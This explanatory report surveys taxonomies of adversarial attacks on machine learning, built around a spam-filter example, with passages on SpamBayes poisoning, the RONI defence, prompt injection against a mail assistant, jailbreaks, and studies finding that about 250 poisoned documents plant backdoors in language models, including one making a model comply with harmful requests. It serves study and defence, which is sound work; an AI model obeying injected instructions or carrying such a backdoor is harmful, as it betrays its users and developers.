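# Taxonomies of adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems: purpose, strategy, and the passive–active distinction

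## What attackers can reach and the questions used to sort attacks

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, or to extract information its owner meant to keep private, by exploiting the fact that its behaviour is learned from data. Examples include padding a spam message with harmless words until a filter lets it through, slipping false examples into the data a company will use to train a model, and sending an online model thousands of questions to build a copy of it. Breaking into the server that runs the model falls under ordinary computer security instead.

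Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers therefore sort attacks, usually by the attacker's purpose (a wrong output, an outage, stolen information, forbidden help) and strategy, meaning how the attacker proceeds. The definition of "strategy" varies. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, use it for the optimisation problem that the attacker solves, while other authors mean the choice between a passive attack, which only learns from a system, and an active one, which interferes with it.

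### One email filter, from collection to use

Suppose a mail provider wants to sort incoming messages into "junk" and "legitimate" using a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The provider's engineers first collect old messages, each with a label that typically comes from a user who clicked a button. A program turns each message into a list of numbers, its features, such as how often each word occurs. A learning algorithm then looks for settings, the parameters, that make the model's outputs agree with the labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write the model as a function h_θ(x) in *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning, where x is the feature list and θ the parameters. Training means choosing θ to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the labels. In a simple filter, θ can be one weight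 per word plus a threshold, and the program sends a message to junk if the weights of its words add up to more than the threshold.

After training, θ stays fixed and the provider deploys the filter. When a message arrives, the program extracts its features, the model returns a score, and the mail system moves the message to a folder. A provider that wants to keep up with new spam will also retrain on recent mail, so incoming messages may later become training data.

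An attacker can reach into this process at several points. On the training side, Papernot and colleagues rank four kinds of access from weak to strong. The weakest is reading some or all of the training messages. This doesn't change the filter, but it lets the attacker train a private imitation of it, called a surrogate model, and test spam on that before sending any. The second is injection, adding messages to the collection, which is easy with email because anybody can send it. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large attempts against Gmail around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of messages hoping to corrupt the filter so that later malicious mail would pass. The third is modification, editing messages or labels already in the collection, which requires a break-in or an untrustworthy supplier. The strongest is logic corruption, in which the attacker tampers with the learning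 algorithm itself and so in effect controls the model.

After training, the attacker can still write the messages that the filter has to sort. The attacker can also query the filter, meaning send it an input and see the output, by opening an account with the same provider and checking which folder each draft lands in. The parameters are harder to obtain while they are on the provider's servers. If the provider ships the filter inside a phone app, someone may take the app apart and recover them. Papernot and colleagues mention this route for models on smartphones generally.

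### What the attacker wants

In computer security, harm is described by which of three properties a system has lost. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can get at information. Integrity means that information and the system's behaviour are free of unauthorised tampering. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. When a spammer gets a message past a spam filter, the filter has lost integrity, because the spammer chose its output. If an attacker makes the filter junk so much genuine mail that the staff switch it off, it has lost availability. A rival who works out the filter's word weights, or finds out whose mail was in its training data, has breached confidentiality.

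Integrity and availability attacks are hard to separate. Papernot and colleagues observe that attackers often use the same means for both, and that availability makes little sense for a model considered apart from the system around it. In their example, a self-driving car stops because an attacker has manipulated the input to its vision model. The model's output was wrong and the owner lost the use of the car, so this can be classed as an integrity attack on the model or an availability attack on the car.

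Taxonomies also differ in what they call confidentiality. Biggio and Roli, like Vassilev and colleagues, use "privacy" instead, and include both theft of information about the model and exposure of people's records. But a firm whose word weights leak has lost a trade secret, while nobody has lost privacy in the everyday sense. Papernot and colleagues keep both terms and choose between them according to who distrusts whom. An owner who distrusts the users wants the model kept confidential, while patients whose records trained a medical model may want privacy from its other users.

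### When the attack happens

Most attacks happen either during or after training, and the best-known names for attacks follow that division. Poisoning is tampering with training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves, as the Gmail attackers tried to do. Evasion is changing an input to a trained model so that the model handles it wrongly, as the spammer does by padding a message.

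A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add spam containing an odd phrase to a filter's training data, labelled "legitimate", and must then include the same phrase in later spam to get it past the filter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

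Some attackers try to obtain information without changing the model. Reverse engineering means working out a model's decision rule or other hidden properties from its behaviour, for example by sending trial messages to learn which words a spam filter penalises. Model extraction is reverse engineering that yields a copy of the model or some of its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step towards another goal. For example, a spammer with a good copy of the filter can use it to plan an evasion attack.

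Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest method is to check the model's loss on that record. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was included. Knowing this can be enough to cause harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis.

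### What the attacker knows and can change

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two. Few real spammers will ever have white-box access, and researchers study it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

Biggio and Roli define the middle ground more precisely by splitting the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data D, the feature set X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. An attacker with perfect knowledge has (D, X, f, w). A hat over a letter marks a substitute that the attacker had to collect or estimate. For example, a spammer might know that the provider counts words and uses a weighted sum, but have neither the training messages nor the weights. The spammer can gather similar mail and train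 a surrogate on it, which gives (D̂, X, f, ŵ). A black-box attacker has to collect or estimate all four parts, which gives (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

Biggio and Roli argue that even an attacker with "zero knowledge" knows something, so they do not leave that attacker's knowledge blank. Anyone who attacks a junk filter knows what it is for, and therefore roughly what the training data looked like. The attacker also needs some idea of which features count. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches programs as they run, whose verdict an attacker cannot change by adding code that never executes.

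Authors also define these labels differently. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, whereas Papernot and colleagues apply it to an attacker with *some* information about the model or its training data, so the same attack can be white-box in one survey and gray-box in another. Black-box attacks also vary, because a service that returns a confidence score reveals more per query than one that returns only a category. A spammer who checks which folder a message lands in learns only the category.

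What an attacker can change is separate from what the attacker knows. The NIST taxonomy lists six capabilities for attacks on classifiers and similar predictive models: control of the training data, control of the inputs at the time of use, control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit". Unlike the others, the label limit is a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, a spammer can send emails that become training data, but the recipients decide which to mark as junk.

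Attackers are also limited in how much they can change an input. Spam has to stay readable, and malicious software has to keep working once disguised. For images, researchers often set a numerical limit. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical example of letting an attacker alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

### One particular outcome, or any error

Papernot and colleagues express the search for an evasive input as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change r to an input x for which h(x + r) = l, where h is the model and l is a wrong category. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses l in advance, for example to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and untargeted if any category other than the original answer will do.

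"Targeted" has a second meaning, which concerns whose input is misclassified. One attacker might want a particular fake invoice to get past a junk filter and reach a particular accountant, while another wants any spam to reach anybody. Biggio and Roli use "error specificity" for which wrong category the attacker wants and "attack specificity" for which inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and they warn in a footnote that other authors mix the terms. If the filter has only two categories, each message has only one possible wrong answer, so error specificity can't distinguish the two attackers, but attack specificity can. The NIST taxonomy uses "targeted" in both senses. In its pages on evasion, a targeted attack produces a category that the attacker selected, and in its pages on poisoning, a targeted attack changes the predictions on a few selected samples.

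### What changes with a large language model

Suppose the provider adds an assistant that summarises mail, drafts replies and can send them. It would run on a large language model, a model trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. Its open-ended output alone makes the scheme harder to apply. Anyone can count the junk messages a filter let through, but there is no formal definition of "harmful" advice. Rando and colleagues describe how researchers use a second language model as the judge, often with set-ups that count every non-refusal as a successful attack even when the content is harmless.

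Researchers also place fewer limits on attacks against language models. An attack on an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture, because changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog doesn't fool the classifier. The developer of a language model may want certain text never to appear, whatever the input, so researchers allow almost any input. Some also allow the attacker to train the model further. Rando and colleagues note that this would be pointless against an image classifier, because the attacker could just train it to be inaccurate. Membership inference is less clearly defined too, because when the same passage recurs all over the web, it is unclear what counts as one record.

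A more practical difference is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same input, so the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all arrive as one text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the decades-old flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. In prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions placed in its input. The injection is indirect when those instructions arrive in material the model reads for someone else. Anyone who can send an email can try this against the mail assistant. Attacks can do more harm when the model has tools, because a bad output may then send a message or execute a command.

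An attacker can also use a language model to attack third parties. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. Vassilev and colleagues list this misuse as a separate purpose, alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy.

### What a classification is for

Sorting attacks is most directly useful for choosing defences. Removing suspicious messages from a spam filter's training data can reduce the effect of poisoning, but it does nothing about a spammer who rewrites a message after the filter is trained. The heading "privacy", under which Vassilev and colleagues place both membership inference and model extraction, is too broad for choosing a defence. They point out that differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any single record can affect the result, bounds the success of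 membership inference but gives no guarantee against model extraction.

Researchers also need the categories to compare results. A filter that withstands a thousand black-box queries may fail immediately against an attacker who has its weights, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states what the attacker knew and could change. The NIST taxonomy gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, for use in incident reports and audits. In slides on the 2025 edition, lead author Apostol Vassilev described this index as a way to refer precisely to attacks and mitigations and to help companies build products that check compliance.

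An attack gets a place on every axis because the questions are largely independent. Three of them, about the attacker's influence, the kind of harm and the specificity, go back to a taxonomy that researchers at Berkeley published in 2006. Here are some attacks on the imaginary mail provider, each with one answer per question:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | When | What the attacker knows | What the attacker changes | Which outcome |
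|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding spam with harmless words | Integrity failure | Use | The folder each test message lands in | The message | The attacker's own spam passes |
| Sending junk full of everyday words, to spoil retraining | Availability failure | Training | That the filter counts words | Training data | Any genuine mail goes astray |
| Planting a trigger phrase | Integrity failure | Training and use | How mail enters the training collection | Training data and the message | Mail with the phrase passes |
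| Testing whether a letter was in the training data | Confidentiality breach | Use | The letter, and the filter's scores | Nothing | An answer about one chosen letter |
| Hiding instructions in an email to the assistant | Depends on the instructions | Use | That the assistant reads incoming mail | Text that the assistant processes | One chosen action |

Indirect prompt injection, in the last row, has no fixed purpose. The hidden text might tell the assistant to forward the user's mail, give a false summary or waste time on an endless task, so Vassilev and colleagues list the attack under privacy, integrity and availability.

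## A spam filter and the 2006 Berkeley taxonomy

The Berkeley taxonomy started from intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network's traffic and flag possible break-ins. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked how an attacker could make such a program fail if it learned its rules from data, and sorted the possible attacks along three axes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) revised the definitions and used a spam filter for its examples instead.

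### The three axes

The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the trained classifier without interfering with its training. Poisoning is causative, while padding a spam message with harmless words is exploratory.

The security-violation axis describes the error that the classifier makes. For a spam filter, a "positive" is a message classified as spam, so a false negative is spam in the inbox and a false positive is a genuine message in the junk folder. An integrity attack produces false negatives. An availability attack denies service to legitimate users, and in the 2010 version it usually does so through false positives, because a filter obstructs people mainly by blocking mail they want. The broader 2006 definition counted errors of either kind if there were enough to make the system unusable. An attack that gets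 so much spam through that users give up on the filter is therefore an availability attack by the 2006 definition, but the 2010 wording suggests an integrity attack.

Barreno and colleagues treat the specificity axis as a spectrum. It runs from targeted attacks, which concern one particular input or a handful, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class of inputs.

### Eight attacks on one filter

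Two answers on each of three axes give eight classes. The 2010 paper has a hypothetical attack for each, all against a filter that scores the words in a message:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train the filter to pass any one of several variants |
| Causative, availability | Train the filter to junk one particular genuine message | Train the filter to junk much of the normal mail |
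| Exploratory, integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Disguise many spam messages and use whichever gets through |
| Exploratory, availability | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies | Flood any of several inboxes, for example at one organisation |

In the causative integrity attack, the spammer influences the filter's training so that it will accept a later message. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who wants to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" While the filter is still collecting training data, the spammer sends the innocent-looking "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that one is harmless, it will pass the other. The spammer has to make sure the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and the attack works less well for words that are already strongly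 associated with spam.

In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending normal mail to the junk folder.

In the exploratory integrity attack, the spammer alters the message, perhaps by swapping typical spam words for rarer synonyms. Too much disguise makes the advertisement less effective. The spammer also needs a way to find out whether the message got through.

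In the example of an exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address forged as the sender. The victim's inbox fills with bounce messages, out-of-office replies and complaints, and the genuine mail is lost among them. This example fits the scheme poorly. The replies aren't spam, so the filter is right to deliver them, and the attack would work just as well against a mailbox with no filter. In addition, "targeted" refers here to one victim, but to one message in the rest of the table.

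Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learned part of a system are uncommon. They suspect that an attacker who wants an outage and can't alter the training data has easier options. One attack on the filter itself would be to send masses of emails with pictures to a filter that runs slow image analysis on each. In 2018 Biggio and Roli left the corresponding cell of their grid empty.

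Researchers had already carried out attacks of both causative kinds. James Newsome and colleagues attacked Polygraph, which learns to recognise viruses whose code changes from copy to copy. They put a useless feature into every malicious sample that Polygraph trained on. Polygraph learned to treat the feature as essential to the virus, so it missed later copies that lacked it. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked Autograph, which writes rules for blocking computer worms. Their machine first scanned the network so that it would look infected, then sent traffic resembling legitimate requests to a particular resource. Autograph responded by blocking the legitimate requests.

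### The attack as a game

Barreno and colleagues also describe each attack as a game between a defender and an attacker. The influence axis fixes the moves. In the exploratory game they run as follows:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure, A_E, for producing the inputs that the classifier will face in use.
3. The defender runs H on training data X, which the attacker has not touched, and gets a classifier f = H(X).
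4. The attacker's procedure generates the test inputs E, using whatever the attacker knows about X and f. The players then add up the costs.

In the causative game, the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T that shapes the training data before the defender runs H. The attacker therefore influences both the classifier and the messages it later sorts. In both games, the defender must commit to an algorithm before seeing the attack.

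The total cost to the defender is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all the test inputs, where x is a message, y its true label and f(x) the classifier's label. A simplifying assumption is that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The other two axes determine which errors have a high cost. In an integrity attack, the high costs fall on spam that the filter passes, and in an availability attack they fall on genuine mail that it junks. An indiscriminate attack spreads the cost over many messages, while a targeted attack concentrates it on a few. For a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid, C is high if the filter junks that bid and zero for every other message.

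The 2006 paper describes a causative game simple enough to solve. A detector takes the average of its training points and accepts as normal anything within a fixed radius of that average. It retrains regularly, but only on points it has already accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant target point submits points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. Each one moves the average, and the region with it, a little closer to the target.

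If the training set holds n points after such an addition, the average has moved by 1/n of the radius. An attacker who starts from N clean points and adds M malicious ones can therefore move it by at most 1/(N+1) + 1/(N+2) + … + 1/(N+M) radii, which is less than ln((N+M)/N). Turning this around gives the bound that Barreno and colleagues report. To shift the region by D radii, the attacker needs

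M ≥ N(e^D − 1)

malicious points. One radius takes at least 1.7 times as many malicious points as there were clean ones, and two radii take 6.4 times as many. Doubling the clean data also doubles the attacker's work. The model is generous to the attacker in one respect, since no new legitimate data arrive during the attack.

### Poisoning SpamBayes

SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, was much easier to manipulate. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked it through its training data.

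SpamBayes learns from messages labelled "spam" or "ham", its name for legitimate mail. It gives each word w a raw score:

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

A word that occurs only in spam scores 1, and a word that occurs only in ham scores 0. Since a word seen in two or three messages is weak evidence, the filter then mixes the raw score with a preset value x:

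f(w) = s/(s + N(w)) · x + N(w)/(s + N(w)) · P(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages containing the word, and s sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh x. To judge a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines their scores into a message score between 0 and 1, using a statistical method developed by Ronald Fisher. By default, it labels messages that score up to 0.15 as ham, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

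Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a client's surname occurs in five of the ham messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. An attacker sends 100 emails containing the surname, and the filter trains on them as spam. The surname now occurs in about 2% of the spam and 0.1% of the ham, so its raw score rises to 0.95. The scores of common words are harder to change. If "invoice" occurs in 500 ham messages and 50 spam messages, 100 attack emails containing it raise its raw score only from 0.09 to 0.23. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the later NIST report, that the attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because rare words' scores are the easiest to shift but those words are less likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

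Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation periodically retrains the filter on everyone's mail. The attacker could write any message body, but had little control over the headers and could not get a message into the training data as ham. This last restriction, which the NIST taxonomy calls a "label limit", hardly hinders the attacker, because the attack emails really are spam and anyone labelling them by hand would mark them as spam.

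The paper tests two causative attacks on availability. One of them, the dictionary attack, is indiscriminate. The attacker sends emails that each contain so many different words that almost any genuine message will share words with them. One version used the 98,568 words in the Aspell English spelling dictionary, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words in posts on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. A third simulated an ideal attacker who includes every word that could occur.

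When 101 attack emails from the Usenet version, 1% of the total, were added to a training set of 10,000 real emails, half of them spam, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. The Usenet version did more damage than the Aspell version because people type slang and misspellings that aren't in a dictionary. Message counts understate the attacker's contribution, because attack emails that made up 2% of the messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

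The focused attack is targeted. The attacker knows something about one future message, such as a rival's bid, and sends spam containing words the message is likely to use, including the names of companies, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues simulated this by letting the attacker guess each word of the target message with a fixed probability. They used an inbox of 5,000 messages, 20 target messages and 300 attack emails (6% of the inbox, though the paper's text gives 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, 60% of the targets changed category. Partial knowledge is enough because the spam scores of the guessed words rise far more than those of the remaining words fall.

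### A defence that worked against one of the two

Both papers tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. The defender trains one small filter without a candidate message and another with it, then compares them on a "quiz set" of labelled messages. If the candidate causes substantially more errors, the defender leaves it out of the training data. In the 2010 version, Barreno and colleagues repeated the comparison on several samples. They counted an effect as substantial if it was more than three standard deviations worse than the median effect of ordinary messages.

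They then poisoned 1% of the messages, roughly ten emails, in training sets of about 1,000. The table gives the share of genuine mail that the filter still labelled ham. In the rows for focused attacks, this share covers only the target messages.

| Attack | Labelled ham, no defence | Labelled ham, with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
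| Dictionary, Aspell words | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI caught every dictionary email. When a focused attacker guessed every word in the target email, RONI caught only a quarter of the attack emails, and the filter still failed to classify most of the targets as ham. This is probably because a dictionary email harms many kinds of mail, including the messages in the quiz set, while a focused email harms one future message that may resemble nothing in the quiz set. The two attacks have the same influence and violation, so a defender who ignored specificity would have expected RONI to work equally well on both.

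The defence also has drawbacks. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and training took around a hundred times as long in an unoptimised version. It may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because they look unlike the spam the filter has already been trained on.

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tried another defence that resets the two score thresholds to suit the current training data. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages, so their ranking might stay the same. The filter stopped labelling ham as spam, but it marked nearly all the spam "unsure" even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

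### The kind of error and the attacker's purpose

Barreno and colleagues mention two motives for the dictionary attack. A spammer might hope that users will lose patience with the filter, switch it off and see the advertisements. A dishonest shopkeeper might want to stop a competitor from receiving customers' orders. The taxonomy classifies the attack as a violation of availability in both cases, even though the spammer, like an integrity attacker, wants to get spam into inboxes.

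Huang and colleagues describe a case with the opposite mismatch. An internet provider uses a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in its traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker planning a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, sends extra traffic along the route the attack will take while the detector is training. The detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal and then misses the attack.

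In a slow version called "boiling frog", the attacker increases the extra traffic by a fixed factor each week. At 5% or 15% growth, the detector missed many more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks to reach the same result but was stealthier. The attacker wants to cause an outage, but this is an integrity attack because the detector's error is a false negative.

The violation axis therefore records how the classifier fails. The attacker's purpose often follows from that, but an incident analyst has to establish it separately.

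### Attackers who want information

The 2006 taxonomy had no category of violation for an attacker who only wanted information, because its two categories, integrity and availability, both consist of classification errors. Barreno and colleagues did write that exploratory attackers use techniques such as probing "to discover information", and they noted that a classifier's decision boundary might reveal confidential facts about its training data. The 2010 definition of exploratory attacks dropped the mention of information and referred instead to exploiting misclassifications.

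Huang and colleagues returned to the older wording and extended it to define exploratory attacks as those that discover information about the detector "or its training data". They also added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information. The taxonomy could now include membership inference, which can succeed even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

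The change also made "exploratory" a more mixed category. It covers both a spammer who sends a disguised message and a rival who only wants to learn the filter's word weights. Neither changes the training data, but both may choose what inputs to send to the filter, so an exploratory attack need not be passive.

### Strategy as an optimisation problem

Biggio and Roli kept the Berkeley axes and arranged them in a fuller description of the attacker, with four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal includes the security violation and the specificity. Capability includes influence, together with any limits on how the attacker can alter the data. Strategy is the solution to an optimisation problem that the other three define:

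D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), over all D_c′ in Φ(D_c)

D_c is the attacker's starting material, such as a draft spam message or a batch of emails intended for the training data. Φ(D_c) is the set of all versions the attacker can turn it into, and D_c′ is one of those versions. θ is what the attacker knows about the system. Given that knowledge, the function A scores each version by how well it serves the attacker's goal. "Arg max" means the version with the highest score, and D_c* is that version. The symbol ∈ allows for ties.

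Nelson and colleagues had already written their two attacks as solutions to one problem of this kind, with different attacker knowledge. The attacker chooses the words of an attack email to maximise the expected spam score of the victim's next genuine message, knowing only the probability that each word will appear in that message. Adding a word to the attack email raises that word's own score without affecting the choice of other words, and a higher word score never lowers a message's score, so adding words never reduces the expected score. An attacker who knows nothing about the next message should therefore include every word, which is the dictionary attack. An attacker who knows the message exactly needs only the words in it, which is the focused attack.

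For evasion, the attacker changes one input at a time. Let f_k(x′) be the classifier's confidence that the altered input x′ belongs to its true category k. The attacker who will accept any wrong answer maximises

max over l ≠ k of f_l(x′) − f_k(x′)

subject to a limit on the distance between x′ and the original input x. The expression is the lead of the strongest wrong category over the right one, and once it is positive the classifier gets the input wrong. This differs from the formulation of Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial inputs have to be minimally altered. The idea comes from research on how unstable neural networks are, where the smallest change is the interesting quantity. A spammer who can afford to change ten words has no reason to stop at the three that would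 barely get the message through.

The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability determine the best strategy in this sense, apart from ties, so strategy isn't a separate category for classifying attacks. Other authors use "strategy" for the passive–active distinction, which describes a choice about how to deal with the system and can't be derived from the formula.

### Backdoors and the number of poisoned documents

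Biggio and Roli list backdoors under integrity, because the system still works normally for everybody else. In their example, the attacker adds training pictures of stop signs that bear a particular mark and labels the pictures "speed limit". These pictures lie far from all the clean examples, so the model can learn the attacker's label for them without changing its other answers. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore don't detect the backdoor. A defence like RONI would struggle as it does with the focused attack, since its quiz set is unlikely to contain the trigger.

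Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so it is important to know how much data an attacker needs to poison one. In the 2006 bound, the attacker's effort grows with the amount of clean data, and the spam experiments measured the poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Earlier work on language models also used a percentage, typically assuming that the attacker controls 0.1% of the text. For a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that means 260 million poisoned tokens, and the number grows with the size of the model because developers train larger models on more text.

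In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is the right measure. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and a stretch of random text. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, repeating each set-up three times and varying the amount of clean text in some.

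The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

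In the SpamBayes formula, the number of attack emails can matter more than their percentage of the training data. If a word never occurs in clean mail, its raw score depends only on the attacker's label, and its final score depends only on N(w), the number of attack emails containing it, however many clean messages there are. A rare trigger phrase in a neural network's training data is similar, but only by analogy, because the network doesn't keep a separate score for each word. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text.

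The pattern held for other backdoors. The researchers trained a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at the trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in its training data. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. This backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

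An attacker could easily supply a few hundred documents. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. But commercial developers fine-tune a model after its initial training to make it helpful and to have it refuse dangerous requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this process. They describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. In their own experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as harmful actions by a model with access to tools, would take more examples.

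All these attacks are causative, but the type of violation is harder to classify. Souly and colleagues call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, which suggests availability, while Biggio and Roli classify backdoors under integrity. The classification depends on who types the trigger. Ordinary users lose the service whenever they write the trigger phrase, but an attacker who alone knows it can spoil only their own answers. The backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests fits neither of the original violations well. Its user wants help the model is meant to refuse, and the Berkeley taxonomy, written with filters and detectors in mind, had no category for that.

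## Eavesdropping on chatbots and the passive–active distinction

An exploratory attack in the Berkeley taxonomy does not alter the training data, but the attacker can still send the system any input they like. Network engineers divide attacks into passive and active, and some machine-learning authors have borrowed this distinction to classify attacks by strategy. The distinction suits an attacker who records another person's encrypted conversation with a chatbot, but it is harder to apply to one who learns by asking the system questions.

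### Definitions from network security

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949; Shirey, 2007), a reference for writers of internet standards, defines an active attack as one that "attempts to alter system resources or affect their operation". In a passive attack, the attacker tries to obtain or exploit information from a system without changing the system.

Shirey divides wiretapping the same way. A passive wiretapper only observes the flow of data, while an active one tries to alter the data or otherwise affect the flow. The word "wiretapping" originally meant connecting a device to the wire between two points, but it now covers intercepting data on any kind of link.

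These definitions depend on what the attacker attempts, so an attack is still passive under them if a wiretapper's equipment accidentally cuts the line. Shirey also notes that a passive attack can supply data for an "off-line" attack, in which the attacker analyses the data on a different computer. For example, a spammer might secretly copy a provider's training mail, train a surrogate model on it and test drafts against that model on his own computer.

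### How machine-learning surveys use the terms

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) review how researchers classify attacks, then score 56 attacks on language models. One classification divides attacks by strategy into passive and active. The paper credits this division to a 2020 paper by Sadeghi and others, so the definitions given here are second-hand.

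Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe a passive attacker as one who gathers information about an application or its users without actively interfering with its operation, for example by reverse engineering a black-box classifier. They describe active attacks, such as poisoning, as designed to disrupt the application's normal functioning.

The passive half of this definition matches Shirey's, but the active half is narrower. An attacker who plants a backdoor alters the model but takes care not to disrupt its normal functioning. This is an active attack under Shirey's definition, but it is unclear how to classify it under the other.

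Reverse engineering is also an awkward example of a passive attack. By the paper's own definition of black-box access, the attacker has to send inputs to the classifier, which a wiretapper doesn't do. The example works if "passive" means leaving the classifier unchanged, but not if it means only listening. The source cited for the example, a 1994 paper by Chiang and others, predates the Berkeley taxonomy by twelve years, so it probably doesn't describe an attack on a machine-learning service.

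Attackers can reverse-engineer a model by listening. *Unraveling Attacks in Machine Learning-based IoT Ecosystems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on networked devices such as sensors and smart-home equipment, describes attackers who infer a model's structure and parameters from a device's energy use, computing time and electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model. They need physical control of the hardware, but in principle they could just listen while the device processes its owner's data.

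Reverse engineering is better understood as a purpose, because an attacker can pursue it passively, by listening, or actively, by sending queries.

### Four tests

Authors who call an attack passive or active may be using any of four tests. The test names below were coined for this report. Each test is a yes-or-no question, and "yes" means the attack is active.

- Interference test: does the attack change the system's data, model or service? This is close to Shirey's definition, except that Shirey goes by what the attacker attempts.
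- Contact test: does the attacker send the system anything? An ordinary eavesdropper doesn't.
- Input-choice test: does the attacker choose the inputs from which it learns? Cryptographers make a similar distinction when they speak of a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker can have any text encrypted and study the result.
- Protocol test: does a participant break the rules of a shared procedure? Cryptographers call a participant passive, or "honest-but-curious", if they follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, which matters when several parties train a model together.

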